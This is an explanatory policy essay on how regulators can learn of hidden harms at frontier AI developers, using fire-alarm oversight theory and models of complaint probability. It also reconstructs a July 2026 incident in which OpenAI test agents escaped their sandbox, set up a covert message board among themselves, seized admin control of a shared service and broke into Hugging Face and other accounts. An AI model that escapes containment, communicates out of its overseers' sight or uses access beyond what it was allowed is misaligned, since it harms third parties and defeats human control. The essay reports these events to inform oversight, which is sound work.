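# Monitoring frontier AI developers when harms are hidden and affected parties are few

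## What does a regulator need to detect, and who could notice it?

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A single model can write software, tutor a child and hunt for security flaws, so the ways it can go wrong are about as varied as its uses. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law regulating these companies since September 2025, and the European Union's AI Act has applied to them since August 2025.

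All of these laws depend on somebody finding out when a developer has hurt people, taken a dangerous risk or broken a commitment. In other fields, victims often alert the regulator, as when a diner with food poisoning calls the health department. Much of what can go wrong at a frontier developer would not be reported this way. The problem may stay on the company's own computers, harm one organisation that does not know who is responsible, or put everybody at risk without having hurt anyone yet.

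### The companies and the laws

The American laws define frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to, so a company can fall under the law before it has anything to sell. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Illinois copied both thresholds in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and New York adopted the revenue threshold by amendment, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure,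 to identify models that pose "systemic risks", according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training.

Few companies meet these thresholds. The National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says the Illinois law will likely cover "only a handful" of developers. When a draft of SB 53 still had a revenue threshold of $100 million, the explainer *SB 53 FAQs* listed two developers known to qualify, xAI and OpenAI.

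Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that SB 53 has no registration mechanism, so California officials have no register of the companies they are supposed to monitor. Illinois will have one. From January 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement there, and the state will publish their names. California may still fix this gap through a yearly review of the law's definitions, described on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The first review is due by January 1, 2027, and the department must consider whether anyone besides the developer can verify that a company meets the definitions.

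Four laws matter most in late 2026:

- California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026, the date in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).
- New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 and amended in March 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.
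- Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its audits and published safety frameworks start a year later, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, set out.
- The EU AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has had power to enforce those duties since August 2, 2026.

A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the EU AI Act's main rules for high-risk AI systems. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the package did not change the August 2026 enforcement date, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives the same date. Models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

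The regulator is a different kind of body in each jurisdiction. California's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports, and the state's attorney general brings cases in court. Illinois splits the work in much the same way. New York will administer its law through a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Davis Polk. In Europe the regulator is the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission.

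### What a regulator would want to know

Injury is the easiest item to picture. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the state House, argued at its signing that the harms had already begun. In WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), he cites an AI-inspired mass shooting and the use of AI systems against a municipal water and drainage utility. The state laws aim mainly at larger harms. In California and Illinois, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. Officials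 who enforce these laws therefore spend most of their time looking for a kind of event that may never have happened.

Regulators also need to know whether companies keep their safety promises. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that describes how they test models for dangerous capabilities and what safeguards they apply. Outsiders cannot tell whether a model passed a test or staff skipped it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law offers no systematic way to check, which leaves enforcement dependent on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The advocacy group was arguing against SB 53 as a national model, but Kwon and Casper, who were not making that case, also found no independent verification mechanism in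 the law.

Loss of control means that a model acts against the intentions of the people running it and they cannot readily stop it. This was once hypothetical, but by November 2026 *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, could list documented cases of models that exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to external databases. The owner of a database might notice an intruder, but if the model never leaves the developer's network, only the developer's engineers could notice a loss of control.

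Theft of model weights is even harder to notice. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold everything the model has learned. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters or usage limits. Because copying leaves the original in place, a regulator would normally hear of the theft only if the company's security staff had caught it.

A regulator also needs to detect internal deployment, which Kwon and Casper define as making an AI system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. These systems are past the development stage and already write code, design experiments and analyse user data, often with fewer restraints than customers would encounter. Companies use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and may let a model change experimental code or launch training runs. Internal use is also extensive.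 Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code.

A released product draws user reports and scrutiny from outside researchers, the press and rivals, while a model in internal deployment draws none of these. SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a model, but it defines "deploy" as making the model available to a third party, so a company never owes this report for a model it keeps to itself. Instead, large developers write a confidential summary for the state of any assessments of their own of catastrophic risk from internal use, and send it every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule.

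### Four ways a harm can stay hidden

A hidden harm is a harm or risk that the people exposed to it cannot notice, or cannot trace to the developer, when it arises. Harms are hidden for different reasons, and who might notice one depends on the reason.

Some harm stays inside the company. If an AI agent that runs a developer's experiments began to switch off the logs that let staff review its actions, and an engineer found out a week later, nobody outside the company would have lost anything. A regulator would still need to know, because the company may be about to sell a version of the same model to millions of people. Kwon and Casper describe a human variant, in which an employee with the right permissions redirects an internal system towards a harmful goal, on purpose or through careless instructions. The possible witnesses are a few employees who depend on the company for their salaries.

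A risk that has not yet caused harm can go unnoticed. For example, a model might be able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, but sit behind a filter that a determined user could get round. Until someone does, the filter will appear to work, and any evidence of the risk will be in test results, if the developer ran the tests. For this reason, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at the governor's request before SB 53 passed, that policy should draw on modelling, simulation and adversarial testing as well as observed harms. They concede that experts disagree about how likely the severe outcomes are. A regulator who acts on predictions will sometimes act on wrong ones, but one who counts only observed harm will miss this kind of risk until the harm occurs.

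Thinly spread harm is different, because it has already happened and each person's share is too small to notice. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that gives a powerful internal model detailed data on its users' behaviour and has it tune the service to hold their attention. Each user loses a few minutes a day and has no way of knowing why. Or suppose employers screen a million job applicants with a model that wrongly denies one in a hundred of them an interview. None of those ten thousand people can tell the model's error from ordinary bad luck. Only someone with the whole data set could see the harm. The state laws hardly cover such cases, since the 50 deaths or injuries must come from a single incident. Critics quoted by CalMatters (2025) also object that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out disinformation and the perpetuation of racism and sexism.

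In other cases the victim sees the harm but cannot trace it to the company that caused it. Engineers at a water utility under attack would find the intrusion, the malicious code and some network records. That evidence might not show which company's model helped write the code, or whether a model helped at all. The developer may have a record of the conversation in which the attacker asked for help, but not know that the attack went ahead. If the attacker ran a stolen copy of the model on his own machines, the developer would not have that record either.

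Many AI harms are visible. In January 2026, the European Commission opened a formal investigation into the social network X over its AI tool Grok, after manipulated sexually explicit images and possible child sexual abuse material appeared on the platform (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Anyone could see the images and tell which platform they were on.

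### Few companies, few complainants

Monitoring is harder when few parties are affected, but having few companies to watch helps the regulator. An agency responsible for thousands of restaurants has to sample, but one responsible for six or eight developers can read every document they file and know their safety staff by name.

There may also be few affected parties, meaning people or organisations who are harmed and could therefore complain. An affected party might be a family, a water utility or a firm such as Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform that was attacked in July 2026. Having few affected parties makes the regulator's job harder, because a single complaint doesn't establish a pattern and an agency that prioritises complaints by number will put it last.

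A rough formula shows how complaints dry up. The number that a regulator can expect is

C = H × n × a × r

where H is the number of people harmed, n the share of them who notice, a the share of those who can attribute the harm to the developer, and r the share of those who bother to report it. Because the terms multiply, one factor near zero is enough to silence everybody. For the job applicants H is ten thousand and n is close to nothing. For the water utility n is 1 and a may be 0.

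H is zero until a risk materialises, however many people are in danger. If a developer's model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a disaster that would kill a million people, it causes a thousand deaths a year on average, and everyone alive may be exposed. Yet in 999 years out of 1,000 nobody dies and nobody complains. A safe developer would also receive no complaints, so the silence is almost no evidence of safety. An official who initially thought the developer equally likely to be dangerous in this way or entirely safe should still put the chance of danger at 49.97% after one quiet year.

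Campaign groups and academics complain about dangers that have not hurt them, but they have no evidence about an unreleased model or an unpublished test result unless somebody leaks it. The official form may not suit them either. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where members of the public can report a "critical safety incident", but that category consists mostly of deaths, injuries and damage that have already occurred.

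### Who speaks first

Information reaches a regulator through four main channels, and the simplest way to tell them apart is to ask who makes the first move.

Complaints come from outsiders, usually a harmed person or a group acting for one. A complaint needs a visible harm and a culprit, which is why much of the trouble described above never leads to one. A whistleblower is an insider, a current or former member of staff who discloses wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. Insiders can know about the disabled logs and the skipped test, but they may lose their careers if they report them.

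Incident reporting laws require a company to notify the regulator when a defined event occurs. These reports can reveal facts that no outsider could have found, but only if the company noticed the event and the event fits the legal definition.

In a routine inspection, the regulator checks a company without waiting for a sign of trouble. Kwon and Casper compare this to nuclear power, where US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors work on site with real-time access to monitoring data. Inspection is the only channel that doesn't depend on a witness coming forward, so it has the best chance of catching a risk before it harms anyone, provided the inspectors understand what they see.

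Inspections and investigations differ in what prompts them. Officials open an investigation because of a particular sign of trouble, as the Commission did with X. An inspection needs no such sign. The legal powers may be identical. The EU's AI Office can demand documents and obtain access to a model for evaluation, and it could use either power on a hunch, on a tip or because it was a company's turn. If only complaints trigger inquiries, investigators will miss whatever the complainants missed.

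Some arrangements fall in between. The AI Office's preferred first step comes close to supervision, which is continuing oversight by officials who may demand information and have discretion over how to use it. Wilson Sonsini reports that the office wants to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and keep its formal powers for concerns that the dialogues do not resolve. Illinois's annual audit resembles an inspection because it happens on a schedule, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. But the developer hires and pays the auditor, and the state receives the report up to 30 days after the company does, with the company's redactions.

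## When can a regulator wait for complaints, and when must it go and look?

Waiting for complaints takes a regulator little effort, because the people who were hurt find the problems. Political scientists have debated for forty years when that is good enough, and most of the debate goes back to a paper about the US Congress.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways Congress can oversee federal agencies. In a "police patrol", Congress examines a sample of an agency's activities on its own initiative. In a "fire alarm" system, it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups complain, and steps in when they do. In the early 1980s many political scientists thought Congress had lost control of the agencies, because it seldom checked what they were doing. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress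 had sensibly chosen fire alarms, and that it seemed negligent because scholars were looking for patrols.

Alarms take up less of legislators' time than patrols because the people who complain put in much of the effort, whereas patrols mostly find agencies doing their jobs. Legislators also learn from each alarm which particular decision has upset somebody, while a patrol misses any violation outside its sample. Where a law is vague about its goals, complaints help legislators see what it means in practice. *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* (Bawn 1994) also summarises the argument that the prospect of an alarm deters some misbehaviour by itself.

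An AI regulator is roughly in Congress's position, with the developer in place of the agency and affected parties in place of constituents. But Cameron and Gordon (2021) note in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* that fire alarms depend on administrative procedures, which give private interests a way to tell Congress when an agency strays. Federal agencies publish draft rules, take comments and defend the results in court. Companies don't owe outsiders any of this, so the comparison is weak on this point, and legislators first have to create a way for outsiders to raise alarms.

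The argument for waiting for complaints assumes that the people harmed notice the harm, know who is responsible, have enough reason to complain, and can complain to someone able to act. These assumptions usually hold when a factory pollutes the river beside a town, but each can fail when a frontier AI developer causes the harm.

### Where the premises fail

People notice when an agency stops their benefits, but not when a developer skips a safety test. Bommasani and colleagues observe that most information about developers' practices comes from the developers, whether by choice, industry custom or legal duty. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper on regulating whole companies, rather than individual models, lists activities a regulator should care about that are unrelated to a model's properties, such as handling new algorithmic secrets and monitoring for insiders who might sabotage safety-critical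 systems. Customers would not notice a lapse in either.

People tend to report only the errors that hurt them. Cameron and Gordon give the example of students, who complain about an unexpectedly low grade but never about an unexpectedly high one. AI users are likely to behave the same way. Someone whose harmless chemistry question a model refuses may well complain, but someone who bypasses the filter and gets real help with a pathogen won't report the fault. A regulator who relied on user complaints would therefore conclude that the models refuse too much.

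It is harder to know whom to blame when one company builds a model and another offers it to the public. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of the AI Incident Database, found that large technology companies were the developers in a significant minority of such cases, typically because another business had deployed their language model. For example, Twitch temporarily banned "Nothing, Forever", an AI-generated sitcom, over transphobic and homophobic dialogue. The ban applied to the show, and viewers had little reason to ask whose model had written the lines. Complaints could still work when the deployer was a public body, but they changed the deployer's conduct. Detroit's police altered their use of facial recognition after three false arrests and one successful lawsuit. The database contains only incidents that somebody noticed and wrote up, so it probably makes blame look easier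 to assign than it is.

According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), European law lets companies that build products on someone else's general-purpose model complain to the AI Office about the model's provider, while citizens complain to market surveillance authorities. This helps regulators hear from the businesses most likely to know which model went wrong, but it does little for a person who never learned that a model was involved.

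Even someone who knows about a harm and who caused it may not complain. Cameron and Gordon describe a free-rider problem among voters, in which those who inform themselves benefit everyone else, so each voter has a reason to leave the work to others. Complaints create the same problem if one is enough to fix the harm for the whole group.

Suppose the burden of complaining is k for each of n victims, and a single complaint secures a fix worth b to each, where k is smaller than b. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. If all the victims follow the same strategy, each complains with the probability that leaves the others indifferent between complaining and waiting, and the chance that nobody complains is (k/b) raised to the power n/(n − 1). When k is half of b, that chance rises from 25% with two victims to about 50% with ten thousand. If k exceeds b, as it may for users who each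 lose a few minutes a day, nobody has a selfish reason to complain.

A lone victim cannot rely on others to complain. A water utility with a large loss and a legal department has good reason to complain, though it may prefer a private settlement if it is also the developer's customer.

Finally, waiting for complaints assumes that someone will act on them. Hall and Miler (2008) point out that when interest groups sound an alarm, individual legislators still have to decide to intervene, and that researchers knew far less about those decisions than about the procedures behind the alarm. Legislators' attention also varies over time. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) reports 782 oversight hearings in the first half of 1983 and 287 in the first half of 1997, excluding those of the appropriations committees. The decline matters if Feinstein is right, in *Congress in the Administrative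 State*, that oversight significantly affects how agencies behave.

A regulator that wants to follow up a complaint about an AI model may be unable to, because it needs the developer's logs and test records. The EU's AI Office can demand these, but California's SB 53 has no independent verification mechanism, so a complaint there that depends on internal records is harder to investigate.

### The chance that anyone complains

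A simple model shows how much the first three premises matter. Suppose a fault harms n people. Each has a chance v of noticing the harm and attributing it to the developer, and each person who does so has a chance c of complaining. Any one person complains with probability vc and stays silent with probability 1 − vc. All n stay silent with probability (1 − vc)^n, so

P(at least one complaint) = 1 − (1 − vc)^n

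In the earlier formula, H is the number of people harmed and n is the share of them who notice. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a frontier developer.

| Case | n | v | c | P(at least one complaint) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many people, faint harm | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.05 | about 0.99 |
| One victim, fairly clear harm | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Harm that nobody can notice or trace | any | 0 | any | 0 |

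In the first case, only 1 victim in 100 works out what happened, and only 1 in 20 of those reports it. The regulator will still almost certainly receive a complaint, because there are ten thousand victims. This is why complaints work well for faulty mass-market products. The single victim is much more likely to complain, with a 50% chance of recognising the harm and a 90% chance of then reporting it, but the regulator will still probably receive no complaint.

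Agencies often want more than one complaint before they act. If officials wait for three, they get them about 88% of the time in the first case, but never when there is only one victim, who complains at most once.

When v is zero, a regulator cannot infer anything about how common the harm is from a lack of complaints. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats* (Buechel and Muehlheusser, 2016) makes a related point about victimless offences such as tax evasion and drug dealing, where the number of offenders caught may reveal little about how many offenders there are.

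If victims come one after another, the model also gives the average number harmed up to and including the first complainant, which is 1/(vc), or 2,000 in the first case. An agency might tolerate that if each victim lost ten minutes to a faulty chatbot, but not if each lost their savings. A high chance of an eventual complaint is therefore a reason to wait only when the damage done in the meantime is small or reversible. The damage from the catastrophes in the state laws would be neither, so even if survivors were sure to complain, that would not justify waiting.

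All of this assumes that people notice and complain independently of one another, but victims often learn about a harm from the same source. Suppose nobody can detect the fault alone, but there is a 1% chance that a newspaper exposes it to all ten thousand people. Each person's chance of noticing is still 0.01, and the average number of complaints is still five. Yet the chance of receiving any complaint falls from 0.99 to about 0.01, because there are usually none and occasionally five hundred. Harm from an AI model is prone to this pattern because its victims all lack the same information. One complaint may prompt others, but that doesn't make the first any more likely.

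### Which complaints deserve belief

A complaint can also be false. Bawn writes that fire alarms are by definition groups that the decision affects, so their reports aren't necessarily credible. A developer that wants to delay a rival's launch might falsely accuse it of skipping safety tests.

Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, worked out when a listener can learn from someone who may be lying. In their game, an agency proposes a new policy, and the legislature must accept it or keep the old one without knowing exactly what the proposal would do. An informed party, called the fire alarm, tells the legislature that the proposal is better or worse than the status quo, and may lie. An outside verifier then reveals the truth with some fixed probability. The legislature can also spend resources to find out for itself before it decides. Learning means only that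 the legislature's beliefs change in response to what it has seen.

Four conditions make it possible for a legislature to learn from an alarm: a penalty for lying, a costly action that the legislature can observe, similar preferences on both sides, and some chance of verification. Except in a few extreme cases, no single condition is necessary or sufficient. If all four are missing, the legislature learns nothing.

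The penalty deters a false accusation if the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance that officials discover the lie, exceeds what the accuser would gain. Suppose a false accusation would gain a developer $1 million in extra sales and carries a $5 million penalty. If officials have a 10% chance of discovering the lie, the expected penalty is $500,000 and the lie is profitable. A 30% chance raises the expected penalty to $1.5 million, which makes the lie unprofitable. Officials still can't be certain that an accusation is true, but they can then rule out lies that would have gained the accuser less than $1.5 million.

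An engineer who resigns to make an accusation has taken a costly action, and officials can infer that she thinks the matter serious. A group that shares the regulator's preferences has little reason to mislead it, but Lupia and McCubbins warn against relying on shared preferences alone, since people can be misled by those they trust.

Verification is the hardest condition to meet in AI. Lupia and McCubbins suggest setting adversaries against each other, so that each has an incentive to expose the other's lies, and they expect this to work best on issues that matter to many informed interests. Few people outside a frontier developer know what happens inside it, so somebody needs access to its records to check a complaint. *The Law of Stop* (2026) proposes giving outside evaluators enforceable rights to inspect models, testing protocols and safety cases (the documents in which a developer argues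 that its system is safe). It describes a similar idea from Dario Amodei, who wants independent evaluators embedded in the laboratories with the access of employees and the right to publish. Such access would also make complaints more useful, because without it a regulator has little way to tell a good complaint from a malicious one.

Bawn argues that the groups most vocal about a regulation are usually those that gain from it and those it burdens, and that both tend to hold more extreme views than legislators or officials. Cameron and Gordon describe a related danger with judges whose dissents alert a higher court to errors below. If a judge dissents too often, over deviations too small to be worth correcting, the higher court may stop paying attention. Campaigners who object to all frontier training could lead an AI regulator to ignore them in the same way. The interests of such groups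 are at least easy to identify, and Bawn thinks legislators usually know the groups' positions better than they know the precise effects of current policy.

### Monitoring or investigation

When complaints are unreliable or absent, the regulator must decide how to spend its own effort. *Monitoring vis-a-vis Investigation in Enforcement of Law* (Mookherjee and Png, 1992) compares investigation, which follows a particular offence, with monitoring, which takes place before officials know what they will find. Officials can therefore match their effort to the severity of the offence when they investigate, but not when they monitor.

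Mookherjee and Png conclude that the regulator must monitor if people under-report offences at some levels of severity, or if investigation costs too much. It should use monitoring alone for small offences, with fines that rise with severity. For large offences, it should set the highest possible fine and vary how often it investigates.

This division of labour works when grave offences come to light, as a bank robbery does. At a frontier developer, serious offences can be less visible than minor ones. A chatbot that insults a customer may draw hundreds of complaints, while staff who give an internal agent broad permissions after it has failed a safety test may draw none. When the most serious offences are the least reported, the regulator has to monitor for them as well.

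Fines under current Californian law are too low to make up for the missing reports. SB 53 caps the civil penalty at $1 million per violation, so a developer that saved $5 million by skipping a round of tests would still be $4 million ahead after the maximum fine for one violation, even if officials always caught it. The damage to its reputation might outweigh that gain.

*Monitoring and Supervision in the Economic Analysis of Safety and Security* distinguishes between laws that punish a harm, laws that punish an act before it does any harm, and laws that block the act altogether. A victim can start the process when the law punishes harm, but an act such as breaking a published safety framework may have no victim, so the government has to start it. Many of SB 53's duties concern acts rather than harms, so a regulator that waited for complaints would rarely enforce them.

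### Which channel suits which harm

The choice depends largely on whether people can notice and trace the harm, and on how many people it affects. In this table, "affected" includes people exposed to a risk that hasn't yet hurt them.

| | Few affected | Many affected |
|---|---|---|
| **Visible harm** | Complaints, provided the regulator acts on a single one, with the developer's incident report as a backstop | Complaints |
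| **Hidden harm** | Whistleblowers and routine inspection inside the company | Routine inspection of test results and bulk data |

Grok's sexualised images belong in the top right cell. A hospital that can prove which company's model corrupted its records belongs in the top left. The disabled logs go in the bottom left, because only a few insiders could know about them. The million job applicants and everyone exposed to a model with a weak pathogen filter go in the bottom right. An inspector would need the whole set of decisions for the applicants and the test results for the filter.

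Harms can move between cells, as when a leak makes a hidden harm visible. Lawmakers can also make harms visible deliberately. If employers had to tell applicants that a model had screened them, and which one, v would rise above zero and some of the ten thousand wrongly rejected applicants would complain. Bawn notes that Congress can design an agency to be easier for particular groups to access, which gives a voice to the interests it wants to help. A simple complaint form does this by raising c, but it doesn't help people for whom v is still zero.

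### The case against patrols

The oldest objection to patrols is their cost, but this matters less when there are few companies to watch. The essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* reports that in 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight largest bank holding companies, or 120 to 160 people in all. The essay counts three to six American companies at the AI frontier. At the Federal Reserve's staffing level, supervising them would take 45 to 120 officials. Recruiting officials who understand the models may be harder than paying them.

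Another drawback of close supervision is the discretion it gives officials. Peter Wills (2025), in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, argues that governments should use supervision only where no other form of regulation can achieve the goal and the goal outweighs the danger of that discretion. He thinks frontier AI meets both conditions. Where people can see a harm and trace it, his test is a reason to wait for complaints.

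McCubbins and Schwartz are right that patrols can also look in the wrong place. Suppose a developer keeps 10,000 logs of its internal agents' work in a month, and ten of them record a serious breach. An inspector who reads 200 at random has only about an 18% chance of seeing any of the ten. If she came back every month for a year, and breaches continued at the same rate, her chance of finding at least one would be about 91%. Repetition helps her, but it cannot help complainants whose v is zero. A tip would help her more than repetition, because she would know which logs to read.

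Officials can improve on random sampling by concentrating on the activities they think riskiest, but then they mostly find dangers they already had in mind. Their superiors may also struggle to judge their work. Buechel and Muehlheusser study an authority that delegates monitoring to an agent and cannot see how hard the agent looks, so a report of no violations could mean that the company is well run or that the inspector is lazy. Most evidence on how much inspectors find in practice comes from other industries.

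The most serious objection is that companies learn to pass inspections. According to the essay on continuous supervision, the more predictable a reporting or monitoring routine is, the more easily a company can satisfy it while ignoring its purpose. The essay also concedes that supervisors depend heavily on companies to select and organise the information they see, and that staff who want to keep a secret can talk in person. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson 2026) models a related problem inside governments that use AI to make administrative decisions. Stable criteria make plain violations easier to catch, but they also let insiders learn what will pass. A developer that faced the same checklist every year could learn the same thing.

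How officials inspect a firm can affect how transparent it chooses to be. Heyes (1994), in *Environmental Enforcement When 'Inspectability' Is Endogenous*, models a polluting firm that can choose how easy it is to monitor. More thorough inspections push the firm towards more transparent technology, while more frequent ones may push it towards less transparent technology and can even worsen its environmental performance. Roughly, a firm gains more from being hard to monitor if inspectors come often and look briefly than if they stay long enough to understand its operations. An AI developer makes a similar choice when it decides what to log and how long to keep it, so short monthly visits could give it a reason to log less.

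## Who noticed the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, and when?

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested internally for hacking ability escaped a supposedly sealed environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call it the first publicly confirmed case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved party's systems on their own from start to finish.

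Hugging Face knew about the break-in but not whose models had carried it out, and OpenAI did not know that its models had broken in anywhere. It took a week and some luck to connect the break-in to OpenAI's models.

### Signs inside OpenAI

Most of what outsiders know about events inside OpenAI comes from the technical report it published on August 26. The company's investigators traced the trouble to April 20, when an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out a task by itself) first wrote a stray file to a service shared by the company's test environments. By mid-May, agents were using the service to leave one another messages. On May 26, some of them reached the internet from environments that were meant to prevent it.

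At about that time, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using this improvised message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access. This was six weeks before the attack, and nobody is known to have noticed earlier.

On June 27, a security monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was probing its research network. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test and found that its agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test, so it continued. They may have expected a hacking test to trigger some alerts.

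A week later, the agents' traffic crashed the shared service. When responders investigated on July 5, they found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. On July 6, OpenAI told the software's maker about the flaw. The hacking tests resumed on July 7, and on July 8 agents were on the internet again.

Two groups of staff had come across the message board before July 5, but the leaders who handled that day's incident did not know it existed, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company conceded in its technical report that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It is now writing rules on which model behaviours staff must escalate and who may halt a test.

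These admissions embarrass OpenAI, which is a reason to believe them, but OpenAI also chose which signals to publish. It hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published a separate review, but OpenAI limited it to the events of July 7 to 13 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The evidence for what staff saw in May and June is therefore mainly OpenAI's own account.

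### From break-in to attribution

Hugging Face later reconstructed the attack from its own logs. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates the first action to 02:28 UTC on July 9 and the last to 14:14 on July 13, after Hugging Face's security team cut off network access. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports about 17,600 actions in total and roughly two and a half days of activity inside Hugging Face's systems. Much of that activity fell on a weekend.

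Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Its AI-assisted monitoring had flagged the intrusion earlier that week. The attacker had reached some internal datasets and credentials, and an autonomous system of AI agents had run the campaign from end to end. Hugging Face had told law enforcement but could not identify the attacker. It also did not know whether the agents ran on a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

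Hugging Face first tried to analyse its logs with commercial frontier models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Its engineers switched to an open-weight model on their own machines and finished in hours what would normally take days. Few victims have the staff and hardware to do that. A school or a small hospital might have learned much less about the attack, or might not have noticed it at all.

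OpenAI read the disclosure as a worried customer. On July 17, it contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 UTC on July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert, this time over unusual use of internal credentials. Responders began stopping the hacking test that afternoon but still saw no connection with Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in on its own systems, and that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), compiled from a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised it was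 the source of the attack.

OpenAI (2026) voluntarily announced on July 21 that it was responsible for the attack. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that California's law did not require the company to report it.

The California Attorney General's office has since given a different account of how OpenAI found out. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack. In OpenAI's published timeline, its own alert came first, and responders were already shutting the test down when they contacted Hugging Face about the credentials. In both accounts, OpenAI needed information from Hugging Face to learn that Hugging Face had been attacked, which is what matters most to a regulator.

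The alert that started the investigation concerned the agents' later actions against OpenAI's own systems, which were separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in. If the agents had stopped on July 13, that alert would not have sounded. Linking the break-in to OpenAI would then have depended on Hugging Face following up the server name in its logs. It might well have done so, but nobody can say how long that would have taken.

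In a July 28 update, OpenAI said that its models had also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four services besides Hugging Face during the same incident, and into a few more during other tests. It promised to notify the services' owners. The models read two of the four accounts without altering them, the kind of intrusion an owner could easily miss.

### What the states learned

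Fifteen state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, wrote to OpenAI in early August. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that they directed the company to keep everything related to the intrusion. In the letter, on the Iowa Attorney General's letterhead (2026), they complained that OpenAI had never confirmed that its isolated environment was in fact isolated. They also asked about any earlier case in which an OpenAI agent had broken into a system, according to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*. They demanded that OpenAI stop this kind of test until it could show that it had such tests under control.

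Alabama went further on August 20 and subpoenaed OpenAI. The Alabama Attorney General's office (2026) said it wanted to know whether the company had broken the state's consumer protection laws. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reports that one of the subpoena's sixteen requests was for the name of every employee who had ever raised a safety concern about any model test. Such a list might lead investigators to the people who saw the signs in May. It would also give the state the names of employees who had raised concerns only with their managers.

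OpenAI published its technical report on August 26, six days after Alabama issued the subpoena, but the subpoena probably did not prompt it. The company had been promising a report since July and had already described the message board at Black Hat on August 5. Willison's timeline of that talk does not include the late May observations or the June 27 alert. The report included both, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* led with them.

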